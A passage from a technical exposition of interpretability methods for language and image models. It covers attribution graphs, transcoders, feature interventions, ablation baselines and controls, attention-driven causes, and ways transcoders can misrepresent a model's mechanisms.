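Hubs are not necessarily important for the answer either. A feature that fires on 20% of tokens and an unrelated feature that fires on 1% will fire together about 2,000 times in a million tokens. Unless the analysis corrects for this, the dense features that are active on almost any prompt will tend to look like hubs. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) relates the co-activation network of a model's neurons to how well the model generates text, but this relation is also a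 correlation.

Co-activation can still suggest groups worth testing. Deng and colleagues (2026) used it to find groups of features for concepts and relations, then showed that amplifying a group made the model give the answer to a different question. The causal evidence comes from this intervention. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes thousands of neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B, found without choosing a behaviour in advance, but groups of at most 128 neurons were both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts.

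## Testing features by intervention

Influence scores, contrasts and co-activation statistics can suggest which features decide an answer, but researchers calculate all of them from an undisturbed run of the model. In an intervention, researchers set a group of features to new values, let the rest of the model run, and check whether the answer changes as expected.

The outcome of an intervention depends on the new values researchers give the features, the layers where they apply them, and how they measure the output. Some choices make a generic feature look decisive, and others guarantee the expected result before the model has run.

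### The steps of a test

A test of the "_6 + _9" feature on "calc: 36+59=" could go as follows.

1. State the hypothesis and its prediction. If the feature sets the last digit of the sum, Haiku should still give a number of about the right size without it, but the last digit should be wrong or uncertain.
2. Fix the group of features to change. Lindsey and colleagues label and group their features before they measure any effects, so they cannot add or drop features to improve the result.
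3. Choose the change. The new value can be zero, the feature's average over other prompts, its value on one other prompt, or a negative multiple of its original value.
4. Choose the layers and token positions.
5. Run the original model and record the probabilities of all the candidate answers.
6. Repeat the test with control features that should not have the predicted effect.

The change itself is simple when a feature writes to only one layer, as in a per-layer transcoder. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write it as an update to the residual stream $h$:

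$$h \leftarrow h + (v - z)\, d$$

Here $z$ is the feature's current activation, $v$ the chosen value and $d$ the decoder vector. If $z$ is 4, setting the feature to zero subtracts $4d$, and setting it to the negative of its original value subtracts $8d$.

### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

While the model runs, making this update at every layer a cross-layer feature writes to can count the feature's effect twice.

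Suppose a feature reads at layer 1 and accounts for 2 units of some signal in the MLP output of layer 2 and 1 unit in that of layer 3, and that the original layer-3 MLP writes its unit only because it reads the 2 units from layer 2. Subtracting 2 units at layer 2 then also removes the unit at layer 3. The intervention still subtracts 1 unit at layer 3, which leaves −1 there. It has therefore removed 4 units, although the feature contributed only 3. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this error could compound over many layers and become quite large.

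They avoid it with constrained patching. They take the MLP outputs from the undisturbed run, change the feature's contribution to each output within a chosen range of layers, and hold those outputs at the new values. In the example, the outputs of layers 2 and 3 become 2 − 2 = 0 and 1 − 1 = 0, so the intervention removes exactly 3 units. After that range, the model runs normally, except that its attention patterns stay fixed.

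The drawback is that the MLPs inside the range cannot react to the change. A longer range includes more of what the feature writes but leaves fewer layers that can respond. In the acronym prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", for instance, the features for "Analytics" work mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layer 13 and beyond. If the range covers these later features, the intervention cannot change what they write. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected that, as they extended the range, the effect on "DAG" would level off before layer 13 and then shrink.

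In iterative patching, researchers recalculate the features inside the range instead. A change at layer 1 alters the features at layer 2, which alter those at layer 3, and so on. This includes indirect effects, at least as the transcoder represents them, but repeated encoding and decoding often produces cascading errors. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing an edge because it limits these side effects.

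### Which results are informative

If a feature reads from a layer within the patched range, the intervention is certain to affect it directly, because the intervention repeats the multiplication that gave the edge its weight. This effect would appear even if the model made no use of the feature.

Suppose that in the graph, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes the answer. Suppressing A reduces B "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it. The test is whether C and the answer also change. B's effects on them must occur beyond the patched range, because the fixed MLP outputs inside it would overwrite those effects.

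Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons the model could differ from the graph's predictions beyond the range. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or a predicted indirect effect may not exist in the original model. They consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence, because these are easy to interpret and don't depend on how the patching works.

For the same reason, the test has to run on the original model. Yang and colleagues traced circuits in Gemma-3-4B, which takes images as well as text, but they replaced its MLPs with transcoders for all their interventions and judged the changes in predictions by eye. They therefore tested whether their circuits describe the substitute model, which could differ from Gemma. Ameisen and colleagues compared how the local replacement model and the original model respond to the same disturbance. One layer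 after the disturbance, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

### Addition, a citation and a state capital

Ameisen and colleagues tested the prompt "calc: 36+59=" by setting each supernode in turn to the negative of its original value and measuring the effects on later supernodes and on Haiku's answer.

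| Suppressed features | Effect on later features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "_6", the last digit of 36 | The last-digit path weakens, and the size path stays mostly intact | 98 |
| "_9", the last digit of 59 | The same | 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The size path weakens, and the last-digit path stays intact | (not described in words) |
| "_6 + _9" lookup features | (not described in words) | Spread over a range of about 5 |
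| "The sum ends in 95" | (not described in words) | Spread over a wider band |

Suppressing features gives good evidence that Haiku calculates the last digit and the size of the sum in parallel. Suppressing "_6" weakened "_6 + _9", "the sum ends in 5" and "the sum ends in 95" but hardly affected "the sum is near 92". Suppressing the size features showed the reverse pattern, so it is unlikely that suppression just damages everything downstream.

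The new answers also fit the general account, since both begin with 9 like the correct one. One possible explanation of their last digits fits only the 98. With "_6" suppressed, perhaps only the 9 is left and the model adds it to itself, giving 18. The same reasoning predicts 92 when "_9" is suppressed, because 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such explanations. Setting the "_6" feature to a negative value also does more than remove the information that a number ends in 6. It puts the model into a state that the feature could not normally produce, because its activation is never negative.

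Replacing one feature with another gives a more precise prediction. In the academic citation, "_6 + _9" helps Haiku predict that volume 36 of *Polymer* appeared in 1995. Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with "_9 + _9", and the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Nine other last digits were possible, so an arbitrary disturbance would probably have produced a different one. They had identified these features from ordinary sums, so the result also shows that the features play the same role in a text without an explicit sum.

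Replacing the Texas features with California ones, which made Haiku answer "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt, works the same way. Lindsey and colleagues found the California features in a second graph, for the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Swaps to some places that are not U.S. states also changed the answer but needed stronger activation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit for state capitals.

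A swap can also work across languages. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym in the right language each time. The features must therefore represent the operation separately from the language of the answer.

An intervention that makes the model give a chosen answer is much stronger evidence that the features decide the answer than one that only removes the original answer. In Birardi and Paulo's experiments, intervening on even random sets of features removed the original answer in most cases.

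### What to measure

A fall in the probability of 95 could mean that Haiku is less likely to give any number or that probability has shifted from 95 to another number. Three measurements together distinguish these cases: the total probability of all numbers, 95's share of that total, and the KL divergence between the output distributions before and after the intervention.

The KL divergence splits exactly along the same line. Let $P_A$ be the total probability of numbers, $P_R$ that of all other tokens, $q_i$ the share of number $i$ among numbers, and $r_j$ the share of token $j$ among the rest. With a prime for values after the intervention,

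$$\text{KL} = \underbrace{P_A \ln\frac{P_A}{P_A'} + P_R \ln\frac{P_R}{P_R'}}_{\text{number or not}} + \underbrace{P_A \sum_{i \in A} q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{q_i'}}_{\text{which number}} + \underbrace{P_R \sum_{j \in R} r_j \ln\frac{r_j}{r_j'}}_{\text{which other token}}$$

The table shows what to expect when researchers set each kind of feature to zero. The figures come from the invented model with four possible tokens, where N is "say a number" and S is "the sum ends in 5".

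| Kind of feature | Total probability of numbers | Share of 95 among numbers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | Unchanged | Unchanged | About 0 |
| Generic (N) | Falls from 0.962 to 0.560 | Stays at 0.787 | 0.43, all from "number or not" |
| Answer-specific (S) | Falls from 0.962 to 0.853 | Falls from 0.787 to 0.468 | 0.36, of which 0.295 is from "which number" |

Ameisen and colleagues recorded the total divergence in their ablation tests, but this measure does not separate these kinds of change. Splitting the total requires no further experiments, because the probabilities of all tokens are available after each run. Researchers only need a list of the tokens that count as possible answers, which they should fix before the test.

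Changes in total probability can understate the effect of redundant features. If the invented model has two "say a number" features, removing one lowers the total probability of numbers only from 0.998 to 0.962, but it lowers the log-odds, $\ln(P_A / P_R)$, by 3, from 6.24 to 3.24. If the model has only one such feature, removing it also lowers the log-odds by 3, from 3.24 to 0.24, but the drop in probability is more than ten times larger.

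The Dallas prompt gives a real example of both patterns, though only in Haiku's answers. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave completions that were not capitals. The "Dallas" features therefore help determine which capital Haiku names, and the "say a capital" features help determine whether it names one.

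The second group may not be purely generic. The "say a capital" features also promote "say Austin" in the graph, so suppressing them could reduce Austin's share among the capitals. Measuring that share would test this.

### The choice of baseline

Setting a feature's activation to zero compares the model with a version in which the feature is off, while replacing the activation with an average compares the prompt with other prompts. The two comparisons can give opposite results for a generic feature.

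Replacing N's activation with its average over sums changes nothing, because N is equally active on all of them. S is active on a tenth of sums, where it adds 2 to the logits of numbers ending in 5, so its average contribution to those logits is 0.2. On 36+59, replacing S's activation with its average lowers the logit of 95 by 1.8, almost as much as setting it to zero.

Comparing the two baselines can therefore help identify background activity. If setting a feature to zero has a large effect but setting it to its average over the prompt family has hardly any, the model relies on the feature, but does so on every prompt in the family. Averaging over ordinary text instead would make N look important again, because N is mostly inactive there.

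Replacing the activation of S with its value from one other prompt narrows the comparison further. The replacement then has an effect only if the sum in that prompt ends in a different digit.

The type of ablation also affects scores for complete circuits. Researchers often measure a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model still behaves as before. Miller and colleagues (2024), as cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that these scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. Two circuits may therefore score differently only because researchers used different ablation methods to test them.

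Later experiments have used different methods. Ameisen and colleagues usually reverse a feature's activation. Hanna and Ameisen set planned-word features to zero or amplified them. For rhymes, they searched by hand for strengths that worked, then multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and the features for the new rhyme by 7. These choices are reasonable for testing whether features can control an output, but they make effect sizes hard to compare between studies.

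### Why zero is often not enough

Setting a feature to zero often leaves the answer unchanged, even when the graph gives the feature a clear role. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations to change Haiku's answer meaningfully. When they turned on features that had been off, they often needed values well above the features' usual activations. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

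An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose everything in the model that represents Texas adds a total of 5 to the lead of "Austin" over "Sacramento", and nothing else affects the lead. The features in the researchers' Texas group supply 2 of the 5, while features they missed and error terms supply the rest. Setting the group to zero leaves a lead of 3, and reversing its activation still leaves a lead of 1. The intervention strength needed to change the answer therefore depends on how much of the mechanism the group covers as well as on how important Texas is.

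The acronym experiment is consistent with this. Reversing the "say _A" group had only a minor effect on "DAG", but multiplying its activation by −5 had a visible effect. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the weak effect partly to the group having only one feature, while groups such as "say D_" have six. The group also affects "DAG" only indirectly, through "say DA_".

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced antonym features with synonym features, they set the synonym features to six times their activation on the synonym prompt. The replacement became effective at about four times that activation, and this threshold was fairly consistent across the three languages. The consistency suggests a shared mechanism, but both activation levels are much higher than the model would normally produce.

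Stronger steering is not always more informative. The most complete measurements come from *DifFRACT*, which applies attribution graphs to FLUX.1, a diffusion model that turns noise into an image in a few steps, guided by a text prompt. The researchers multiplied feature activations by a factor α. For prompts with a red object on the left and a blue one on the right, they amplified a "right" feature and reversed a "left" feature, then compared 80 images at each strength.

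| Strength | Main result |
|---|---|
| 3 | The composition stayed the same in 98.8% of images |
| 10 | The red object appeared on the right in 85% |
| 30 | 59 of the 80 images were degraded beyond recognition |
| 100 | 74 of the 80 images were degraded beyond recognition |

Testing only at strength 3 would suggest that these features do not affect position, while testing only at 30 would mostly show that strong interventions ruin images. Only the result at 10 supports the hypothesis, so researchers need to report how the effect varies with strength. They should also test the controls at the same range of strengths.

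### Choosing controls

The usual control is a random set of features, with the same number in each layer as the tested set. If both sets change the answer equally often, the test provides little evidence about the chosen features in particular.

Hanna and Ameisen tested how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an", using random features from the last position of the prompt for comparison. Setting the random features to zero occasionally made the correct article less likely, but amplifying them did not help the models choose correctly. Amplifying the features for the planned word did help on prompts that required "an". This improvement is therefore better evidence that the planned-word features affect the choice than any harm caused by setting them to zero.

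Random features matched only in number may be less active or have shorter decoder vectors, so scaling them by the same multiple changes the residual stream less. A stricter control would also match the size of the total change at each layer.

A control should also get the same number of tries at finding the best settings as the features being tested. In their acronym experiment, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers that most reduced the logit. The best of several tries will tend to show a larger effect than a typical one, even for unrelated features.

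Researchers can also use related features with low attribution as controls. *DifFRACT* describes two image features that respond to reflections, one in layer 11 and one in layer 12. The first is by far the largest source of the second. Suppressing the layer-11 feature weakened or removed the reflection in 44 of 85 images, according to a human rater who did not know which condition each image came from. Suppressing two other layer-11 features, with about 1% as much direct attribution, left all 85 images unchanged. This shows that the effect is specific to the original feature, though two features with such low attribution are an easy comparison.

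Another control uses the same features and steering strength but changes when the intervention happens. Suppressing a group of text features for "cat" in the first two of FLUX.1's four steps removed the cat in 72.2% of images, while suppressing the same group in the last two steps never removed it. The features therefore matter only early in the process, and the late result shows that steering this strong does not always erase the object.

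### Features chosen by the graph or by co-activation

Random features are a weak baseline because most of them have nothing to do with the answer. *DifFRACT* uses a harder test, which is whether the graph selects better features than co-activation, a method that requires no attribution.

The experiment used prompts for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, which FLUX.1 often draws in red anyway. The researchers had found an image feature for red and used its attribution graph to choose three text features associated with red objects. In a first test on three prompts, suppressing the red feature alone corrected the colour in a minority of images. Suppressing it together with the three text features corrected the colour in 26 to 30 of the 30 images for each prompt.

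The four features could have worked better simply because there were more of them. In a second test, each method therefore suppressed the red feature and exactly three others from the same pool of text features. One method used the three features most active on the prompt. Another used the three whose activity differed most from their activity on a neutral prompt, and a third used the three most often active together with the red feature across 48 prompts. The graph-selected features were the same three as before. A rater who did not know which method was used judged 240 images for each condition, covering eight prompts.

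| Companions of the red feature | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention at all | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| None, red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most co-activation with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Selected from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

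Selection by contrast left 0.8% of the images red, but it destroyed the object in three quarters of the images. It would have ranked first if the only measure had been how often red disappeared. As with numbers, the experiment needs one measure of whether the output is still the right kind of thing and another of which version appears.

Features selected by the graph and by co-activation differ by 5.4 percentage points in the requested colour, a difference that is not statistically significant. The graph-selected features destroyed 13.8% of objects, compared with 21.7% for co-activation, but when a vision-language model judged the same images, this gap shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer significant.

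The failure rate also depends on the choice of prompts, and a different set of eight could have made it much lower or higher. The graph-selected features destroyed the object in all 30 images of a blue strawberry, perhaps because red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable. These account for nearly all of the roughly 33 failures among 240 images.

The test used the same number of features in each set and applied α = −80 to all of them, rather than finding the best strength for each set. The co-activated features may have destroyed more objects because this strength was too high for them. A weaker intervention might have corrected the colour without the damage.

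The graph did better on two other image generators, although only a vision-language model judged these results. The rates cover cases where the unmodified model had drawn the usual colour.

| Model | Requested colour, graph | Requested colour, co-activation | Object destroyed, graph | Object destroyed, co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[dev] | 81.9% | 62.7% | 7.2% | 31.3% |
| SD3.5-medium | 65.7% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 57.6% |

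Across the three models, the results favour the graph over co-activation, but co-activation does much better than expected from a random choice. For colours, features that often fire together with "red" tend to be related to it, so co-activation finds many of the same causes as the graph.

The graph should have a larger advantage when one feature suppresses another, because such pairs rarely fire together. One text feature in FLUX.1 fires on the word "dog" and has negative edges to cat features. Reversing it on dog prompts never produced a cat in 36 images, and suppressing the dog features produced one only once. Combining the two interventions turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of images, even though each was weaker than when used alone. Because the strengths also changed, the joint test does not isolate the suppressing feature's contribution. The result still supports the idea that a model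 may need to lose both its evidence for one answer and its inhibition of the other before it switches.

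## When the graph or the ablation gives the wrong verdict

Attribution graphs hold the model's attention patterns fixed, and so do many of the interventions researchers use to check the graphs. A feature that affects the answer by changing where the model attends can therefore look inert in both. Redundancy and reconstruction errors can also make a cause look like background. Conversely, if a transcoder reproduces the model's activity by a different route, the graph may show a feature having an effect it doesn't have in the model.

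### Features that determine where the model attends

Let $\alpha$ be a head's attention weight on an earlier token and $v$ the amount that information from this token would add to the answer's logit at full attention. For small changes, removing a feature alters the head's contribution by

$$\Delta(\alpha v) \approx \alpha\, \Delta v + v\, \Delta\alpha$$

The graph includes only the first term, because it treats $\alpha$ as a constant.

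Ameisen and colleagues show what an attribution graph can leave out with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options are 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C), and Haiku answers "B". The graph traces the answer mainly to a feature that fires on tokens after "(b)", along with more direct paths from the letter itself, but it doesn't show how the model chose 1945. The researchers then found three "correct answer" features that appear to fire on the right option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

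Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information at option B would add 5 to the logit of "B" at full attention. A head that attends to it with a weight of 0.8 contributes 4. If removing the "correct answer" features lowers the weight to 0.3, the contribution falls to 1.5. The features are therefore responsible for 2.5 of the logit, but they have no edge for this effect because they change $\alpha$ and not $v$.

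A whole word can look unimportant for the same reason. In the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has minimal influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it contributes mainly to the attention patterns.

One check is to ablate a suspected background feature twice, once with the attention patterns frozen and once with them free to change. If the answer changes only in the second run, the feature probably works through attention.

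### Which pairs of features attract attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend attribution graphs to explain attention patterns. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position $q$ to position $k$ is the product of the two residual streams with a matrix $W_{QK}$ between them. If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) describe each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

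$$x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^T W_{QK}\, u_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activations and decoder vectors of the features at $q$, and $b_j$ and $u_j$ are those at $k$. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. With 100 active features at each position, a score has 10,000 terms, so the researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

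They also need to know which heads carry each edge of the graph. The number of possible routes between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. With ten heads per layer and five layers in between, information can pass through one head or the residual connection at each layer, which gives 11⁵, or about 160,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAE features at every layer, so that no edge passes through more than one head in sequence. But the effects through MLPs are then no longer linear, so attributions through them may hold only very close to the given prompt.

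On the World War II question, a fairly small group of heads carried the information about option B. These heads tend to attend to "correct answer" features at all times, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and in some trials added them to option A or C. Haiku's answers changed in ways that supported this account.

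Another of their examples shows how the method can overturn a conclusion drawn from comparing prompts. When asked to answer yes or no, Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". In both cases, the later features that lead to the answer get strong input from features on the word "banana", many of which respond to nouns in general. These inputs differ a little between the prompts, but the differences don't explain the opposite answers, so someone comparing the two graphs could easily dismiss the inputs as shared background.

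One group of attention heads attends to "banana" when the color fits, and its output activates a feature for plausible properties. Another group attends to "banana" when the color doesn't fit, and its output activates a feature for discordant statements. When Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one only in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The banana features therefore help produce both answers, and the pairing of banana with a color determines which one Haiku gives.

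### Generic and specific causes of attention

Attention weights come from a softmax, so the distinction between generic and answer-specific contributions applies to them too. Suppose that a head attends only to the three options. One pair of features adds 3 to the score of every option, and another adds 2 to the score of the correct one, B. The weight on B is then

$$\frac{e^5}{e^3 + e^5 + e^3} \approx 0.79$$

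A list sorted by size would put the first pair on top, even though removing it leaves the weight unchanged and removing the second pair reduces the weight to a third. In a longer text, the first pair would help shift attention from the rest of the text to the options, just as the "say a number" feature shifts probability towards numbers.

Kamath and colleagues can compute contributions at every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter for this competition. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) builds the competition into its method, ACC++. The method splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, and each head's attention matrix into pairs of directions. Each pair has one direction for each of the two positions. A candidate signal is the part of one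 component's output that lies along one of these directions.

ACC++ ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax. It removes them in that order, recomputing the weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the edges of the circuit. Franco and colleagues begin with the components that directly affect the answer's logit and repeat the procedure backward through the model. The method needs only one run of the model and no transcoder, so transcoder errors cannot affect the result.

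An earlier version of ACC++ ranked signals by a linear substitute for the softmax and chose components and directions separately. On sentences with two names, where Gemma-2 2B has to identify the recipient, it found circuits with an average of 688 nodes and 7,086 edges. ACC++ reduced these averages to 87 nodes and 215 edges, and removing the smaller set still brought attention below the threshold, so many of the extra components were not needed to explain where the heads attended.

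Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from texts in which it was strong, then tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The removal test measures attention, so it doesn't show how much each signal affects the answer. Separate ablations on the two-name task suggest that the signals often do.

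### When removing a feature changes little

A feature can look unimportant when removed alone if another feature does the same job, as with the two "say a number" features. When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", Haiku completes it with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that two separate matches between features lead the attention heads to attend to the earlier "Sue". "Mary" features at the end of the prompt match features for the token after "Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle match one another.

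Suppose, for illustration, that each match adds 4 to the right token's score and that ten other tokens have a score of 0.

| Matches present | Attention to the right token |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.997 |
| Either one | 0.845 |
| Neither | 0.091 |

Removing one match costs 0.15, which may not change the answer. Removing both costs 0.91, three times the sum of the two separate losses.

The remedy is to ablate the features as a group. Even 200 features form 19,900 pairs, so researchers cannot test every group and have to choose groups by similar labels, similar edges or the attention heads that carry them. After a group test, they can restore one member at a time. If each member restores the answer on its own, the members are substitutes, but if only one does, the others may have been background.

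A group test can still miss backups outside the group. GPT-2, for example, still almost always got the recipient right after fifteen name features were removed. A feature can also be worth including in an explanation even if the model could do without it. Ameisen and colleagues call necessity a restrictive test because they often see several mechanisms contributing to an answer in parallel.

Self-repair is a different problem, because the backup becomes active only after the ablation. Kamath and colleagues found probable evidence of it on a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and that Haiku completes with "Sally". When they suppressed the features that draw attention to the name in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead. When they also froze the attention of all the other heads, suppressing the features in fewer than half as many heads had the same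 effect. They suspect a "hydra" effect, in which later heads start attending to the name when earlier ones stop, and leave closer study to future work.

The difference between the two kinds of run gives an estimate of the amount of repair. Suppose that removing a feature lowers the answer's lead by 2 logits when the later parts are frozen and by 0.5 when they can respond. The later parts have made up for 1.5 logits. The frozen run better measures what the feature contributed on the original prompt, while the free run shows how much the model depends on it.

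The graph can predict the repair when a feature that was already active responds to the removal, because the graph contains that feature's edges and a signed sum over all paths can include the response. Nothing in the graph predicts a repair that happens because an inactive feature switches on or a head moves its attention.

### Paths that end in an error term

A path traced back through the graph stops when it reaches an error term. Averaged over layers, the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the largest CLT of the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku's. On some prompts, the unreconstructed part matters far more than you would expect from these averages.

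Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refuses, and features related to refusal are active where its reply begins. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms, so the graph cannot show which words led to the refusal. The errors are probably large because such text is unlike most of the CLT's training data.

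Features that feed into an error term can look inert. Suppose feature U helps an MLP recognise a harmful request, and the CLT misses this part of the MLP's output. That part still reaches the refusal features through the error term, but the graph has no edge from U to that term. Ablating U in the local replacement model would not reveal this effect, because the error terms there keep their original values. In the original model, the MLP can respond, so ablating U would weaken the refusal features and reveal a cause that the graph missed.

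Better tracing of attention does not remove this limit. In the World War II example, Kamath and colleagues wanted to know how Haiku computes the "correct answer" features. These features seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error terms hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder leaves out

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) shorten graphs. On the capital-city analogy, they cut the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But some of the steps they remove may be ones the model actually performs. Merging the repeated Copenhagen features seems harmless. In many models, the size of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying a piece of information or later additions will obscure it. A single feature that writes to many layers is a reasonable summary of this repetition.

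But the per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contains more than repetition. Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, then Copenhagen and Denmark features alternately strengthen each other. The CLT graph does not show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues say that if it also happens in the original model, the CLT misrepresents how the model works.

Suppressing the Denmark features halfway through the model would test the two graphs against each other. It should weaken the later Copenhagen features if the exchange is real, but not if the CLT is right.

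A CLT edge is a sum over the layers at which the source feature writes, so splitting it by layer can help locate suspicious shortcuts. Suppose a feature in layer 1 has an edge of 3 to the answer, of which 0.5 comes from what it writes at layer 1 and 2.5 from what it writes at layers 8 to 15. The layer 1 contribution can reach the answer directly through the residual stream. The rest represents the output of the MLPs in layers 8 to 15, which may have used intermediate results that the graph omits. Researchers could split the direct edge from the "=" features to "simple" numbers the same way to see how much of it could be a real first-layer effect.

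Suppressing the source feature should change the answer whether its effect is direct or passes through several steps, so a change in the answer doesn't show which is the case. To tell the two apart, researchers have to disturb the suspected intermediate step.

### Why training can favour shortcuts

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the way researchers train CLTs can produce shortcuts like these. In a small Boolean network with known workings, CLTs could turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step calculations.

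This can happen without any loss of accuracy. For example, suppose a network has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. Its first layer determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer gives a positive answer if both are true. Only four of the 16 possible input combinations have a positive answer. A CLT can learn one early feature for each of these four combinations, and that feature can write the answer directly to the second layer. The CLT's outputs are then right for all 16 combinations. It may still have features for "$a$ differs from $b$", because it must reproduce the first layer's output, but those features no longer lead to the answer. The graph would therefore show the four memorised combinations as the causes, and the comparison of $a$ with $b$, which the network actually uses, would look like background activity.

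The usual penalty on active features makes such a solution attractive. In the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, each feature adds an amount proportional to

$$\tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert\, a\right)$$

to the loss, where $a$ is its activation, $c$ a constant and $W_{\text{dec}}$ a single long vector that joins the feature's decoder vectors for all layers. Suppose a feature writes to four layers with vectors of length 1. The joint vector has a length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features would have lengths that add up to 4. With $c\,a = 1$, the single feature costs $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$ and the four features cost $4\tanh(1) \approx 3.05$. The penalty is about three times higher for the four separate features, whether they represent four copies of the same information or four steps of a calculation.

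This reduction in the penalty matters only if an early feature can predict what the later layers will write. For many calculations, that would take a separate early feature for each combination of inputs. A large CLT has room for many such features, and they add little to the penalty because only one or a few are active at a time.

CLT graphs are not necessarily wrong in general. A large model handles far more than 16 inputs, so memorising combinations may be much less practical. The paper reports preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes give sharply different explanations of the same behaviour in real models. Nobody knows the true mechanism in those cases, so the per-layer explanation could be the wrong one. Per-layer transcoders also have a weakness that CLTs reduce. If one feature is missing from a long chain, the path breaks there, and everything before it may look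 irrelevant.

How serious a shortcut is also depends on what someone wants to know. A shortcut that predicts the model's answers on unfamiliar inputs may be good enough for forecasting behaviour, but it is misleading if the question is whether the model worked out an intermediate result or recognised a memorised pattern.

One possible fix is to penalise the decoder vector for each layer separately, so that writing to four layers carries about the same penalty as using four features. Another is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest jumps but also split up some real repetition. Neither change directly rewards a CLT for using the model's own mechanism, so researchers would still have to test the result against the original model.

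### Memorised examples in a single layer

Transcoders can also misrepresent a calculation within one layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that returns the absolute value of each number in its input. The layer needs two features for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values, and by default the transcoder learned exactly these. Olah then made one particular input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this whole input and produced its output, although the original layer treats it like any other input.

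The reason is again sparsity. Recognising the repeated input takes one active feature, while computing it in the normal way takes three. Olah found that features for recognising repeated inputs appear when the repetition rate multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty is high enough.

The transcoder and the original layer respond differently to a small change in the input. Suppose the transcoder's memorised feature adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three outputs. On the input (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first input falls to 0.9, the original layer gives (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An attribution graph for the repeated input would therefore connect the first input to the second and third outputs, even though it has no effect on them in the original layer.

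Olah's proposed remedy compares the transcoder's Jacobian, which describes how each output responds to small changes in each input, with that of the original layer. Training adds a penalty for the difference:

$$\left\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \right\rVert^2$$

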